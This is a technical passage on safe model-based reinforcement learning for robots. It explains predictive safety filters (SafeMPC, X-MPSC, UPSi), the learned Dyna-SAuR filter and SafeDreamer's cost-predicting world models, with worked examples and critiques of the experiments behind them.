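Short rollouts help only if the model can predict at least one step. SMBPO's four robots come from OpenAI Gym, a collection of test tasks on which MBPO does well. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2024) tested MBPO on 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, another collection with the same physics simulator and similar robots. On six of them, MBPO never improved on a random policy, although SAC learned all six without a model.

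In these six tasks, the error of a single prediction stayed above 25% of the size of the correct answer. For the hopper it stayed above 100%, which is the error of a model that always predicts zero. In the Gym tasks, the error fell well below 25%.

*A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (Barkley, 2025) traces the failures to two design choices. The networks learn to predict rewards and changes in state together, and when the two differ greatly in scale, this suppresses reward learning. Predicting the change in state instead of the next state also inflates the variance of the networks' predictions. Barkley fixes these problems by scaling each predicted quantity separately and training the networks to predict the next state directly. Without these changes, even variants of MBPO that filter, penalise or reject uncertain predictions failed in the same way.

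## Predictive safety filters: checking each action against an escape plan

SMBPO uses its learned model to train a policy, but nothing checks the policy's actions before the robot carries them out. A safety filter adds this check between the policy and the machine. It passes on a proposed action if the system can stay safe afterwards, and otherwise replaces it.

Wabersich and Zeilinger proposed a general filter of this kind in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018; final version 2021). They compare it to a driver assistance system that can overrule a student driver. Because the filter handles safety, the learner can be any algorithm, even one that ignores the constraints. The filter's job is also easier than the learner's, since it only has to keep the system safe and doesn't have to perform the task well. Unlike Berkenkamp's stable region, the filter is not tied to one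 policy.

Some safety filters evaluate a function that marks the boundary of the safe states, and others are trained by reinforcement learning. A predictive safety filter instead plans ahead at every time step, as in model predictive control. It looks for a sequence of actions that starts as close as possible to the proposed action and ends in a state known to be safe, rather than the sequence that minimizes an objective function.

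### Finding a way out

The plan has to end in a terminal safe set, a set of states in which a known backup policy can keep the system safe indefinitely. For a car on an empty road, this could be standing still with the brakes on. At each time step, the filter does the following:

1. It predicts the set of states R₁ that the proposed action a could lead to, given the model's uncertainty.
2. It looks for further actions that lead from R₁ through R₂, R₃ and so on to a set R_N inside the terminal set, without any of these sets touching an unsafe state.
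3. If such a sequence exists, it lets the system take action a. If not, it looks for a valid plan that starts with a different action, as close to a as possible, and applies that action.
4. If it finds no plan at all, it applies the next action of the last valid plan.

A single optimisation covers the first three steps:

minimise ‖a − u₀‖² over u₀, …, u_{N−1}, with R₁, …, R_{N−1} in the safe set and R_N in the terminal set

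If the proposed action is safe, the minimum is zero and the filter leaves the action unchanged.

The car in the earlier example drives towards a wall at 6 metres per second and knows only that full braking slows it by between 3 and 5 metres per second per second. It is 10 metres from the wall, and the policy proposes to keep the same speed for half a second. The car would then be 7 metres away and need at most 6 metres to stop, so the filter allows the action. If the policy proposes the same action again, the car would end up 4 metres away, where it might not be able to stop in time. The filter therefore looks for the gentlest braking that still leaves enough room to stop. If the car can set gentle braking exactly, this is about 1.9 metres per second per second. After half a second, the car is travelling at 5.04 metres per second and is 4.24 metres from the wall, which is the distance it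 needs to stop in the worst case.

### Why one valid plan is enough

The proof that the system stays safe is by induction over time. Suppose the filter has a valid plan u₀, …, u_{N−1} and applies u₀. If the error bounds hold, the next state lies in R₁. The filter has already checked that the remaining actions lead from every state in R₁ to the terminal set, where the backup policy can take over, so it still has a safe continuation even if it finds no new plan. The same argument applies at every later step. For the induction to start, the system needs an initial valid plan. It has one if it starts in the terminal set, because it can follow the backup policy.

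A failed search is therefore not dangerous in itself. The optimiser can miss plans that exist, as long as every plan it returns is valid. If the search fails several times in a row, the filter keeps following the old plan until the system reaches the terminal set.

The guarantee does not weaken with every step if the model is calibrated, because one probability then covers all the plans together.

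If the bounds are wrong, the induction fails at its first step, because the next state can lie outside R₁, where the rest of the plan is unchecked. Suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 2.5 metres per second per second. The car is 4.24 metres from the wall but now needs 5.09 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at about 2 metres per second even though it follows its escape plan. The filter approved the actions that led to the crash, and by the time the error shows up in braking, the car can no longer avoid the wall.

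Wabersich and Zeilinger point out in *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) that even minor deviations from the assumptions can leave the filter without a solution. They add a second planning problem that penalizes constraint violations instead of forbidding them, so it always has a solution. Its plans steer the system back towards states where the original filter works. The filter can then still choose a sensible action after an error, but it cannot prevent a crash if a car no longer has enough road to stop.

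The terminal set can be wrong too. Being parked keeps a car from hitting a wall, for example, but a lorry can still roll into it. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) points out that in unknown and changing surroundings, a robot has to construct this set while it is moving.

### How the error bounds grow with the plan

*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) works out escape plans of this kind for Gaussian process models. Its controller, SafeMPC, chooses actions itself rather than filtering a separate learner's, but it relies on the same inductive argument. It requires a rough physical model, a bound on the complexity of that model's error, and a backup policy for a small safe region.

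SafeMPC encloses the possible states after each step in an ellipsoid. Unlike PILCO, it does not treat the model's errors at different steps as independent, but adds up the worst cases. For a system with one state variable, the ellipsoid is an interval around the predicted state, and its half-width r grows according to

r(n+1) = |A + BK| r(n) + βσ + L_g √(1 + K²) r(n) + ½ L_h (1 + K²) r(n)²

A and B describe how strongly the next state responds to the current state and the action. K is the strength of the feedback rule that corrects deviations from the plan. βσ is the error bar of the Gaussian process. L_g limits how fast the model's error can change away from the predicted state, and L_h limits the curvature of the physical model.

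Take a slightly unstable system with A = 1.1, B = 1, βσ = 0.1, L_g = 0.1 and no curvature. The half-widths over five steps are as follows:

| Step | No corrections (K = 0) | With corrections (K = −0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.24 |

If the terminal set extends 0.5 to either side of the goal, no plan of four or more steps can pass without corrections, because the interval no longer fits inside the set. With corrections, a five-step plan fits with 0.26 to spare. But the corrections use some of the motor's force, which leaves less for the plan itself.

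The size of the error bar also determines how much the agent can do. If βσ doubles to 0.2, the interval after five steps has a half-width of 0.48 even with corrections. The plan must then aim almost exactly at the goal, and the filter rejects most proposals. If βσ is set to 0.02, the half-width shrinks to 0.05 and the agent can move almost freely. But if the model's true error is 0.1, the system can leave this narrower interval at the first step.

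Koller and colleagues tested different plan lengths on a simulated pendulum that had to stay upright, starting from 25 measurements. With one-step plans, the agent could go only one step outside the safe region and soon stopped learning anything new. It learned the most about the model's error with four-step plans. With five-step plans, the uncertainty at the end of the plan was so large that the agent explored too cautiously, especially at first. The pattern was similar in a 200-step run without resets, which Berkenkamp's method could not generally manage. The researchers measured the information gained, not the number of falls. They also fixed β at 2, as in the 2017 experiment, so the proof does not strictly cover the test.

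Wabersich and Zeilinger avoid calculating the sets. Their filter plans a single path with the model's best guess but tightens the constraints from step to step. At step i of the plan, it reduces every limit by the fraction

εᵢ = ε (1 − ρ^(i/2)) / (1 − ρ^(1/2))

where ε reflects how large the model's errors can be and ρ how well the system can correct them. In their test, ε was 0.02 and ρ was 0.99. The reduction is 2% at the first step and 38% at the twentieth. A plan of 58 steps would have no room left at all.

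The test was a simulated pendulum that had to swing up without going more than 5 degrees past the upright position. The terminal set was slow movements within 30 degrees of hanging straight down, so every plan had to include a way back to the bottom. Because of the tightening, a 20-step plan had to end within about 19 degrees of that position. The filter also confined its plans to states and actions where the model's error bars were small. After eight attempts, or 30 seconds, the pendulum reached the top without violating any constraints, while the same learner violated constraints without the filter. The filter intervened less often as the model improved.

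The accompanying theorem states that for every ε, the filter is safe if the model error is small enough. To find out how small, Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest simulating many systems and lowering the permitted error until all of them stay within the limits. But the simulated systems come from the model's own estimate of what is plausible, so this procedure would not reveal an error in that estimate.

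Checking only one step ahead avoids the growth of the bounds. *Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models* (Zhao, He and Liu, 2022) uses a safety index that rises when an obstacle is near or approaching fast. Whenever the index is too high, the filter permits only actions that lower it for every outcome within the error bars of a Gaussian process. The filter needs no escape plan because the design of the index guarantees that such an action always exists. However, the method needs data from a grid over the whole state space before learning starts, including states close to a collision.

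### Five networks that all have to agree

*Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (Gronauer, Haider and colleagues, 2024) replaces the Gaussian process with an ensemble of five neural networks. Its filter, X-MPSC, uses each network to predict a separate series of ellipsoids, and a plan is valid only if all five series stay within the constraints and end in the terminal set. The filter corrects the actions of an MBPO agent, which learns from the same networks.

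The method needs about 8,000 measurements from a safe but poor controller, or less than three minutes of operation at 50 measurements per second. It starts with a small terminal set and enlarges it during training to the convex hull of all states from which the filter has found a plan, meaning the smallest shape without dents that contains them. This assumes that everything between two safe states is safe, which is false if there is an obstacle between them. To keep the agent from exploiting errors in the model, the filter uses the hull from several rounds earlier. *Safety Assessment in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes a related approach, planning back to states the agent has already visited, so nobody has to write constraints by hand.

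Gronauer and colleagues tested X-MPSC in simulation on a pendulum, a cart with a pole, a two-jointed arm and a drone with 12 state variables. It had far fewer violations than five other safe-learning methods on most tasks, but earned slightly less reward than the best of them. Adding a rough physical model, with parameters wrong by 20%, cut violations by roughly another factor of ten, leaving none on the pendulum and almost none on the drone. The cart was harder because its pole starts in an unstable position, and the terminal set soon grew to include states from which the controller could not yet recover.

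Larger ensembles led to fewer violations but made the filter more cautious, because one network's wrong prediction can block a safe action. The filter failed to find a plan in usually at most 2% of steps, but in the worst case on the arm it failed in about 39%. Computing time grows with the cube of the plan's length and of the number of variables, so the researchers used networks with at most 20 units per layer.

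### UPSi: planning only where the networks agree

Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, argue that X-MPSC often fails because it does not stop the planner from exploiting the model where data are lacking. Each network's ellipsoids describe the noise it predicts, and these estimates can be wrong there too. In their own filter, UPSi, noise widens the predicted sets, while model uncertainty determines where the plan may go.

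UPSi measures certainty with Infoprop's ratio K = Σ/(Σ + Σ_Δ), which falls from 1 towards 0 as the networks' disagreement grows relative to the noise. The filter averages K over all state variables and permits a state and action only if the average reaches a threshold, which was 0.9 for the pendulum and the drone and 0.7 for the cart. With a single state variable, a threshold of 0.9 allows a disagreement variance of up to 11% of the noise variance, and 0.7 allows up to 43%.

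A high average can hide a state variable that the model has no information about. If K is 1 for 11 of the drone's 12 state variables and 0 for its roll angle, the average is 0.917. The filter would accept the plan, even though roll is one of the angles it has to keep within limits.

Within the permitted region, UPSi assumes that the combined prediction is unbiased and that the networks do not underestimate the noise. The predicted sets then only have to cover the noise and the error from approximating curved dynamics with straight lines. With one state variable, the half-width follows

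r(n+1) = |F| r(n) + √ε σ + e(n)

where F is the share of a deviation that carries over to the next step, σ the standard deviation of the noise, √ε the number of standard deviations the noise can reach, and e(n) an upper limit on the approximation error. SafeMPC has the term βσ for model uncertainty in this place, so its planner may cross an unfamiliar area if there is plenty of room around it. UPSi's planner has to stay out.

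Wabersich and Zeilinger had already confined plans to areas where the model is certain, but UPSi obtains the restriction from the neural networks that MBPO trains anyway. The restriction applies even to the first action of a plan, so the agent never deliberately tries an action on which the networks strongly disagree. The permitted region can grow only if data from near its edge also make the networks agree slightly beyond it. Frauenknecht and colleagues assume that the region never shrinks, although retraining a neural network can make its predictions worse in places.

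With these assumptions, they prove that the predicted sets contain every possible state. They tested this on a simulated cart with a very accurate model and known constants, and all 100,000 simulated paths stayed inside the sets. A supplementary proof uses the induction argument to show that a valid plan always exists. It also assumes that each new plan's sets fit inside the old plan's.

### What UPSi achieved without its guarantee

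Frauenknecht and colleagues tested a simpler version during learning, and they state that the guarantee no longer applies to it. This version makes no corrections along the plan and requires only the centre of each predicted set to lie in the permitted region. It also adds the variances of the noise, whereas the proof adds the widths. If deviations carry over unchanged and each step contributes one unit, the half-width after the drone's nine steps is 3 units in the simplified version and 9 in the proof. The smaller set covers the likely outcomes but not a run of large deviations in the same direction. If the search fails so often that the old plan runs out, the program applies the learner's action unchecked.

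The pendulum had to swing up while avoiding an area on its left. The cart had to move 1 metre to the right and keep its pole within 24 degrees of upright. The drone had to rise from half a metre to 1 metre without tilting more than 10 degrees. The researchers compared MBPO with the UPSi filter, MBPO with the X-MPSC filter, MBPO alone and SAC alone, running each method eight times.

UPSi had substantially fewer violations than X-MPSC, and the difference was larger on the cart and the drone than on the pendulum. Its returns were on a par with all the other methods, including those without a filter. The paper shows violations and returns only as curves, but it gives figures for how the two filters behaved:

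| Task | Filter | Training steps without a plan | Actions changed in tests | Seconds per search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | UPSi | 0.04% | 11–52% | 0.04–0.10 |
| Pendulum | X-MPSC | 0.56% | 0–50% | 0.25–0.96 |
| Cart | UPSi | 0.75% | 46–96% | 0.27–1.68 |
| Cart | X-MPSC | 7.15% | 0–80% | 0.41–9.05 |
| Drone | UPSi | 0.42% | 81–100% | 10.0–25.8 |
| Drone | X-MPSC | 0.65% | 0–39% | 4.7–37.2 |

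The ranges span the lowest to the highest of the eight runs. UPSi intervened more often than X-MPSC but got stuck less often. On the drone, it changed nearly every action, yet returns barely fell, so most of the changes were probably small.

Computing time rules out real use on all but the simplest system. The pendulum's controller could act up to 25 times a second, but the drone's needed at least 10 seconds for each action. A drone that adjusts its motors 50 times a second would need a search at least 500 times faster. These times can't be used to compare the two filters fairly, because the filters use different optimisers.

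Frauenknecht and colleagues present neural networks as the way to apply predictive filters to larger systems, but their networks had only two layers of 16 units, and their largest system had 12 state variables, as in the 2024 tests. They tuned UPSi by trying many combinations of settings, which is harmless in simulation but could cause many failures on a real machine. For X-MPSC, they used the settings its developers had reported as best.

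### Filters that rely on a physical model

Predictive filters on real machines often use a model that engineers wrote in advance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Ideas from Model Predictive Control* (2026) computes all permissible combinations of state and action before learning starts. During training and afterwards, the filter only has to move each proposed action to the nearest permissible one. On a laboratory device with one degree of freedom, the agent explored safely and its policy converged. This method avoids UPSi's long searches, but the permissible set is only as accurate as the model used to compute it, and the computation becomes harder with every additional state variable.

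A learned model can still be useful in a system whose safety filter does not depend on it. *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader* (2026) describes a construction vehicle with few sensors. The researchers trained its policies without considering safety, in a simulator that contains a learned model of the loader. That model is too slow for the filter, which has to plan while the loader is moving, so the filter uses a simple formula for how the loader responds to commands. A wide safety margin allows for the formula's errors. The researchers could also have steered the loader with this formula, but the margin would have made it follow its path less precisely. They tested the whole system on the real loader under construction-site conditions.

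## Dyna-SAuR: a filter learned inside the model

Frauenknecht and colleagues name the slow search for an escape plan at every time step as a main limitation of UPSi. Dyna-SAuR, which Eisele and colleagues released in April 2026 and revised in November, does most of the computation in advance. It trains a neural network as the filter, using reinforcement learning on rollouts in a learned model. While the robot is moving, a computer only has to evaluate the network and solve a small optimisation problem for each action.

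Dyna-SAuR stands for "Dyna-style safety augmented reinforcement learning". Dyna is Richard Sutton's 1991 architecture, in which a learner trains on imagined data, as in MBPO. Dyna-SAuR starts from a set of recorded data and a definition of failure, such as a torso that tilts too far. It does not need a physical model or a terminal safe set.

### Leaving the known region counts as a failure

A filter trained inside a model can exploit the model's errors, just as a policy can. To avoid a predicted fall, it could steer the robot into an unfamiliar posture that the model wrongly predicts is safe. Dyna-SAuR removes this incentive by applying the same penalty when a rollout leaves the region where the model is certain as when the robot falls.

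The certain region consists of all pairs of a state s and an action a for which

H(s, a) ≤ λ₁

H is the entropy of the prediction, which Infoprop uses to measure lost information. λ₁ is Infoprop's limit for a single step, and 99% of the recorded steps stay below it. In Infoprop, exceeding λ₁ only ends the rollout. In Dyna-SAuR, exceeding the limit on the total information lost still only ends the rollout, without any penalty.

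The threshold comes from the model's own training data, so "certain" means about as certain as the model is on those data. Even a model that predicts everything poorly would count as certain on 99% of them. The first data set therefore has to be good enough to train an accurate model.

The filter should keep the robot in states from which it can stay both safe and certain. Eisele and colleagues call the set of these states the certain viability kernel. A state belongs to it if some policy has a probability of at least 1 − δ of keeping the rollout away from unsafe states and inside the certain region for T steps. T must be finite because the noise is unbounded.

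Suppose a car has only driven on asphalt, and gravel begins 4 metres ahead. The car is travelling at 6 metres per second and needs 4.5 metres to stop, so it will reach the gravel even if it brakes fully. The gravel may be harmless, but the model has no data on it, so the car is already outside the certain viability kernel. The filter treats the edge of the gravel like a wall. If the car approaches the edge slowly, however, the new data may extend the region where the model is certain a little further.

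Dyna-SAuR uses this effect in a loop:

1. Train an ensemble of seven networks on all the data so far.
2. Train the filter entirely in this model.
3. Train the control policy, which pursues the task, on real and imagined steps while the filter corrects its actions. This takes 40,000 real steps.
4. Add the real steps to the data and return to step 1.

As the region where the model is certain grows, the next filter can permit more actions. The filter and the control policy both start from scratch in every round, since a network trained on early data can get stuck in a poor solution.

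Before step 3, the program tests the filter in 1,000 or 2,000 imagined rollouts, depending on the task. It moves on when the average length of these rollouts stops improving. The program sets no minimum length, so a filter that still fails often in the model could start controlling the real robot. The check that Polymenakos and colleagues added to PILCO was stricter in this respect, because it blocked any policy whose predicted risk was too high.

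### A flat boundary between allowed and forbidden actions

For every state, the filter has to describe which actions it allows. Dyna-SAuR takes its description from Lavanakul, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Filters for Black-Box Dynamical Systems by Learning Discriminating Hyperplanes*. They consider systems whose motion depends linearly on the action:

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)a

Many mechanical systems have this form, with a as the motor forces. Let h be a function that is positive inside a safe set and zero at its edge. To remain in the set, the system must not let h fall when it is at the edge, which means

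∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)a) ≥ 0

The action appears only in a linear term, so the actions that satisfy this condition form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. The boundary is a line for two-dimensional actions and a plane for three-dimensional ones.

A real controller holds each action for a short time, which makes the true boundary slightly curved. Lavanakul and colleagues prove that for short enough time steps, some half-space still contains only safe actions, as long as the safe actions are not confined to isolated points or a thin line. The half-space may exclude other safe actions. For example, if a car can pass an obstacle on the left or the right but must not drive straight on, a half-space of steering angles can include only one of these options.

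In Dyna-SAuR, each component of an action lies between −1 and 1. The filter outputs a vector u with a length of at most 1, which determines the allowed actions as follows:

w = u/‖u‖, b = (2‖u‖ − 1)‖w‖₁, allowed if w · a ≥ b

Here ‖u‖ is the length of u, and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of w's components. The direction of u sets which side of the boundary is allowed, and its length sets how strict the filter is.

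For a robot with two motors and u = (0.6, 0), the length of u is 0.6, so w = (1, 0) and b = 0.2. The first motor's command must therefore be at least 0.2. If the control policy proposes (−0.5, 0.3), the filter moves it to the nearest allowed action, (0.2, 0.3). The second motor's command stays the same because the boundary does not restrict it. If u is (0.3, 0.3), the two commands only have to add up to at least −0.30, so the same proposal passes unchanged.

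As the length of u approaches zero, the filter allows every action. At a length of 1, the boundary touches the edge of the range of possible actions. Since the boundary never lies outside this range, at least one action always remains, so the filter always returns an action, whereas a search for an escape plan can fail. But this means the filter also returns an action in an irrecoverable state, where every action leads to failure.

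### Why the encoding matters

Lavanakul and colleagues had already trained such filters by reinforcement learning, using a method that Eisele and colleagues call DH-RL. Its network outputs w and b directly. This makes learning harder, because doubling both gives the same boundary, and many combinations put the boundary outside the range of possible actions. Dyna-SAuR's vector u describes every useful boundary exactly once.

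DH-RL also learns by trying actions on the real system or in a simulator. It receives a positive reward while the system satisfies its constraints and a zero or negative reward when the system breaks them, so on a real robot it would have to cause failures to learn what to forbid. In its original tests, a single DH-RL filter was used for three different tasks on a cart with a pole, and it allowed far fewer violations than a constrained learner, often none. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot, it did no better than that learner. Lavanakul and colleagues observed that the task policy visited different states from those the filter had trained on.

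To reduce this mismatch, Dyna-SAuR trains its filter on imagined rollouts, and in about half of them the latest control policy proposes the actions, with some noise added. In the other half, the proposed actions are pure "pink" noise, which changes gradually and so can push the robot in one direction for longer than independent random actions would. The filter is therefore trained on both the policy it will soon have to correct and many others.

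Dyna-SAuR also starts most training rollouts from states where the filter's decisions matter. On the cart task, 65% of rollouts start from states in high-reward rollouts, where an overly strict filter would reduce performance most. Another 30% start 10 to 50 steps before a failure, when a better filter might still have prevented it. The remaining 5% start from the real task's starting states.

### Balancing caution and freedom

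The filter receives a reward of 1 for each step that the rollout stays within both the safe states and the certain region. If the rollout leaves either, the filter receives −1/(1 − γ) and the rollout ends. The experiments use a discount factor of γ = 0.99, which makes this penalty −100. The penalty equals the discounted sum of a reward of −1 at every step from then on, which is how SMBPO penalises a fall when its constant C is 1.

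A rollout that fails after n good steps has a total reward of

(1 − 2γⁿ) / (1 − γ)

The discounted return is −100 for an immediate failure, −21 for a failure after 50 good steps, 27 after 100 and 98.7 after 500. The maximum is 100, so a failure 500 steps away lowers the return by only 1.3 points. Training therefore does little to teach the filter to prevent hazards that develop slowly.

Eisele and colleagues invert the formula to get an expected time to failure from the filter's estimated total reward. This is exact only if the time to failure does not vary. A value of zero corresponds to certain failure after about 69 steps, but also to an even chance of failing immediately or never. The filter assigns both situations the same value, although an engineer would probably prefer one of them.

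With this reward alone, the filter could allow a single cautious action in every state. Its training objective therefore includes a term that favours short vectors:

maximise Q(s, u) − c‖u‖

Q is the estimated total reward, and c is 0.1 for the cart and 1 for the walking robot. The term lets the filter trade some safety for fewer restrictions. Compared with certain safety, a 0.5% chance of immediate failure lowers Q by one point. On the walking robot, removing all restrictions in a state can gain up to one point, so the filter could accept a risk of nearly 0.5% to remove them. On the cart, the corresponding limit is 0.05%.

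The control policy's reward falls by the distance between the action it proposed and the one the filter chose, which gives it an incentive to need few corrections. In the example with (−0.5, 0.3), that distance is 0.7. The control policy learns from its own proposal, while the model learns from the corrected action, because that is the action the robot carried out.

Tests of another learned filter, *FAITH* (2026), support training the policy together with the filter. When the policy trained without the filter's corrections, it did not adapt to them and its returns fell. Safety also declined slightly, probably because the policy proposed more unsafe actions, which made it harder to learn a good filter. Cutting the maximum penalty for harm to a quarter of its usual value made the system less safe, while doubling it left safety unchanged and slightly lowered returns.

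### At most one failure per run on the cart

Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on two simulated tasks. In goal-reaching CartPole, which has four state variables and one action, a cart has to drive to a target on its right while balancing a pole and keeping the pole's angle and the cart's position within limits. The second task uses Walker, a two-legged robot from the MuJoCo simulator, with 17 state variables and six actions. The robot has to walk as fast as possible while keeping its torso's angle and position within limits.

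They compared Dyna-SAuR with three other methods, running each ten times with different random seeds. PPO-Lagrangian combines proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common model-free algorithm, with a Lagrange multiplier that penalises expected failures. DH-RL learns a filter without a learned model. Infoprop-Dyna learns the task from Infoprop rollouts but does not account for safety.

Dyna-SAuR had at most one failure per run on CartPole. On both tasks, it reduced failures by at least two orders of magnitude compared with every other method. It also earned more reward than PPO-Lagrangian and DH-RL on CartPole, and about as much as PPO-Lagrangian on Walker. Infoprop-Dyna earned the most on both tasks, so the filter's caution reduces reward. The paper plots the returns and the other methods' failures as curves, without listing totals.

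The final CartPole filter allowed almost any force when the pole was near upright and moving slowly, and became stricter as the pole leaned further or moved faster. When the pole was in danger of falling to one side, the filter allowed only forces that could help prevent the fall.

To find out which parts of the filter's design mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time:

| Change | CartPole | Walker |
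|---|---|---|
| Output w and b directly, as in DH-RL | No reliable filter, low returns | Most failures and lowest returns |
| Remove the term that favours short vectors | Good filter, but lower returns | Lower returns |
| Start rollouts only where the task starts | More failures, slightly lower returns | More failures, lower returns |

The encoding was clearly the most important of the three. All three variants kept the penalty for leaving the certain region, so this comparison does not measure how much of the safety comes from that penalty.

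The experiment also cannot separate the benefit of the filter from the benefit of simulating failures in a learned model, because none of the competing methods combines such a model with a safety penalty, the way SMBPO does. DH-RL was at a disadvantage on CartPole because its filter trained for 30,000 steps, while Lavanakul and colleagues had used 5 million for their own cart task. The result is good evidence that Dyna-SAuR needs less data than DH-RL, but weaker evidence that its finished filter is better.

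### The data collected before the count begins

The failure counts exclude the initial data. For CartPole, the researchers collected 30,000 steps with a standard controller that balances the pole. For Walker, they used 4 million steps from a partly trained reinforcement-learning agent that could step forward and keep its balance. In both cases, they added noise to the controller's actions and replaced every second action with a random one so that the model would learn the effects of many actions.

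At the standard simulation speeds, this is about ten minutes for the cart and almost nine hours for the walking robot. Half of the actions in those nine hours would be random, which could damage a real machine. The Walker data set is also more than ten times larger than the 300,000 steps in which MBPO learned to control the four-legged ant. Dyna-SAuR therefore loses much of the data efficiency that makes learned models attractive for robots. The agent that produced the Walker data also had to learn to balance first, and the count omits any falls during that training too.

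The comparison is still reasonably fair because Infoprop-Dyna received the same initial data, and PPO-Lagrangian and DH-RL trained for the same number of steps before the researchers started counting their failures. But the result applies to a robot that someone can already operate fairly safely for a long time. Like Yang and colleagues, Eisele and colleagues consider some prior knowledge unavoidable.

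### Why exploration stalls on Walker

On CartPole, the initial data lay far from the target, so the certain region had to grow before the cart could reach the target. As the region grew, returns gradually rose. On Walker, the difference between the first and last regions was smaller, and returns were high but stopped improving. The robot still learned a walking gait that was absent from the initial data. Eisele and colleagues nevertheless list efficient exploration in systems with many state variables as a limitation.

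The problem arises partly because Dyna-SAuR's control policy receives no reward for visiting the edge of the certain region, whereas Berkenkamp's agent deliberately chose the most uncertain of the safe experiments. Dyna-SAuR's policy explores only through noise and its search for a higher task reward. The penalty for corrections even discourages it from approaching the edge, because the filter is more likely to intervene there. With 17 state variables, the region would also have to grow in many more directions.

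### Errors inside the certain region

Dyna-SAuR's safety depends on the model being accurate wherever the networks agree. If the model is wrong there, even a filter that works perfectly in the model could fail on the real robot. In *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, Frauenknecht and colleagues write that the method "does not yield rigorous guarantees", because it learns from a limited sample of rollouts.

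They argue that disagreement is a good indicator of model error as long as the networks are flexible enough to represent the real dynamics. In an illustration with a small data set, disagreement and model error both increased away from the data. In the earlier Infoprop study, Frauenknecht and colleagues compared imagined and real rollouts for a simple random walk. They found no substantial bias, and the imagined states spread slightly more widely than the real ones. For a safety filter, a spread that is slightly too wide is better than one that is too narrow, because the filter then plans for larger disturbances than actually occur.

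Small model errors can still add up over a long rollout. Suppose the model's probability for any set of next states is wrong by at most 0.001 everywhere in the certain region. Over 100 steps, the real probability of failure can then differ from the model's prediction by up to 0.1, so a filter that never fails in the model could fail in up to 10% of real runs. This limit depends on the worst error anywhere in the region, so a low average error on test data does not rule out such failures.

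The robot can also change after the model has learned its behaviour. If a joint wears out, the networks' predictions will still match each other for postures that were common in the training data, even though those predictions are now wrong. The filter continues to treat these postures as certain until the next round of training, which may be up to 40,000 steps away.

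## World models that predict cost from camera images

Dyna-SAuR received the state of its walking robot as 17 numbers, and an engineer could define a fall by setting limits on some of them. A robot that sees through a camera receives pixel values instead. Even a small colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 of them, and none is the distance to an obstacle. The robot has to work out its state from the images, and it usually has to learn from examples which states are unsafe.

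A world model is a learned model that compresses camera images into an internal state and predicts how the robot's actions will change that state. Researchers can also train it to predict the reward and the cost at each step. A program can then estimate a policy's total cost from predicted sequences and try to keep that cost within a safety budget, as a constrained decision process requires.

### From pixels to a predicted cost

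Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, use a type of world model that Danijar Hafner and colleagues developed in 2019 for planning from images. It has four parts:

1. An encoder compresses the current image into a short code z.
2. A recurrent network keeps a memory h and updates it at every step from the latest code and action.
3. A predictor guesses the next code before the next image arrives.
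4. Decoders estimate the image, the reward and the cost from h and z, which together form the internal state s.

While the robot is moving, the encoder corrects the internal state s with every new image. When the model imagines future steps, it has no new images, so it uses the predicted code in place of the encoded one and can continue for as many steps as needed. The decoders compute reward and cost directly from s, so the model doesn't have to generate images of those steps.

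The model learns from recorded sequences of images, actions, rewards and costs. Leaving out the weights of the terms, it minimises

D(z, ẑ) − ln p(image | s) − ln p(reward | s) − ln p(cost | s)

where D measures how far the predicted code ẑ is from the code z that the encoder computes once the image arrives. The other terms penalise the model for giving a low probability to what really happened. If the robot touches an obstacle and the model gave this a probability of 0.9, the cost term is only 0.1. If the model gave it a probability of 0.01, the term is 4.6.

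The memory is necessary because a camera shows only what is in front of it. A robot that has just passed an obstacle and turned away can avoid backing into it only if h still contains the obstacle's position. In their survey of 163 works, *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe two ways the internal state can lose a hazard. The memory can become out of date when something moves out of view, or the encoder can discard the hazard to save space. They point out that a detail can be irrelevant to reward and still matter for safety. A floor's colour, for example, may not affect how fast a robot reaches its goal, but it could mark the edge of a danger zone.

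### Putting a price on predicted cost

As in MBPO, the policy trains on imagined sequences that start from recorded moments. SafeDreamer's sequences are 15 steps long. Since a hazard may come later, a second critic estimates the future cost after the last step, just as the usual critic estimates future reward. If c₁, c₂ and so on are the predicted costs and V_c is the cost critic, the simplest estimate of the total is

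J_c = c₁ + γc₂ + … + γ¹⁴c₁₅ + γ¹⁵V_c

The policy then maximises J_r − λ(J_c − d), where J_r is the predicted reward, d the budget and λ the Lagrange multiplier. After each round, the program updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + μ(J_c − d))

The step size μ determines how quickly λ reacts.

Suppose a robot can take one of two routes. Crossing a field of hazards earns 30 points and has a predicted cost of 60, while a detour earns 20 points and has a predicted cost of 10. The budget is 25, μ is 0.004 and λ starts at zero. The table leaves out λd because it is the same for both routes.

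| Update | λ before | Score of the short route | Score of the detour | Predicted cost of the better route | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 30.0 | 20.0 | 60 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 21.6 | 18.6 | 60 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 13.2 | 17.2 | 10 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 16.8 | 17.8 | 10 | 0.16 |

At a λ of 0.16 the short route scores higher again, so the cycle repeats. Like the warehouse cart, the robot mixes its two routes in the long run. It takes the short one 30% of the time, so its average cost is exactly 25.

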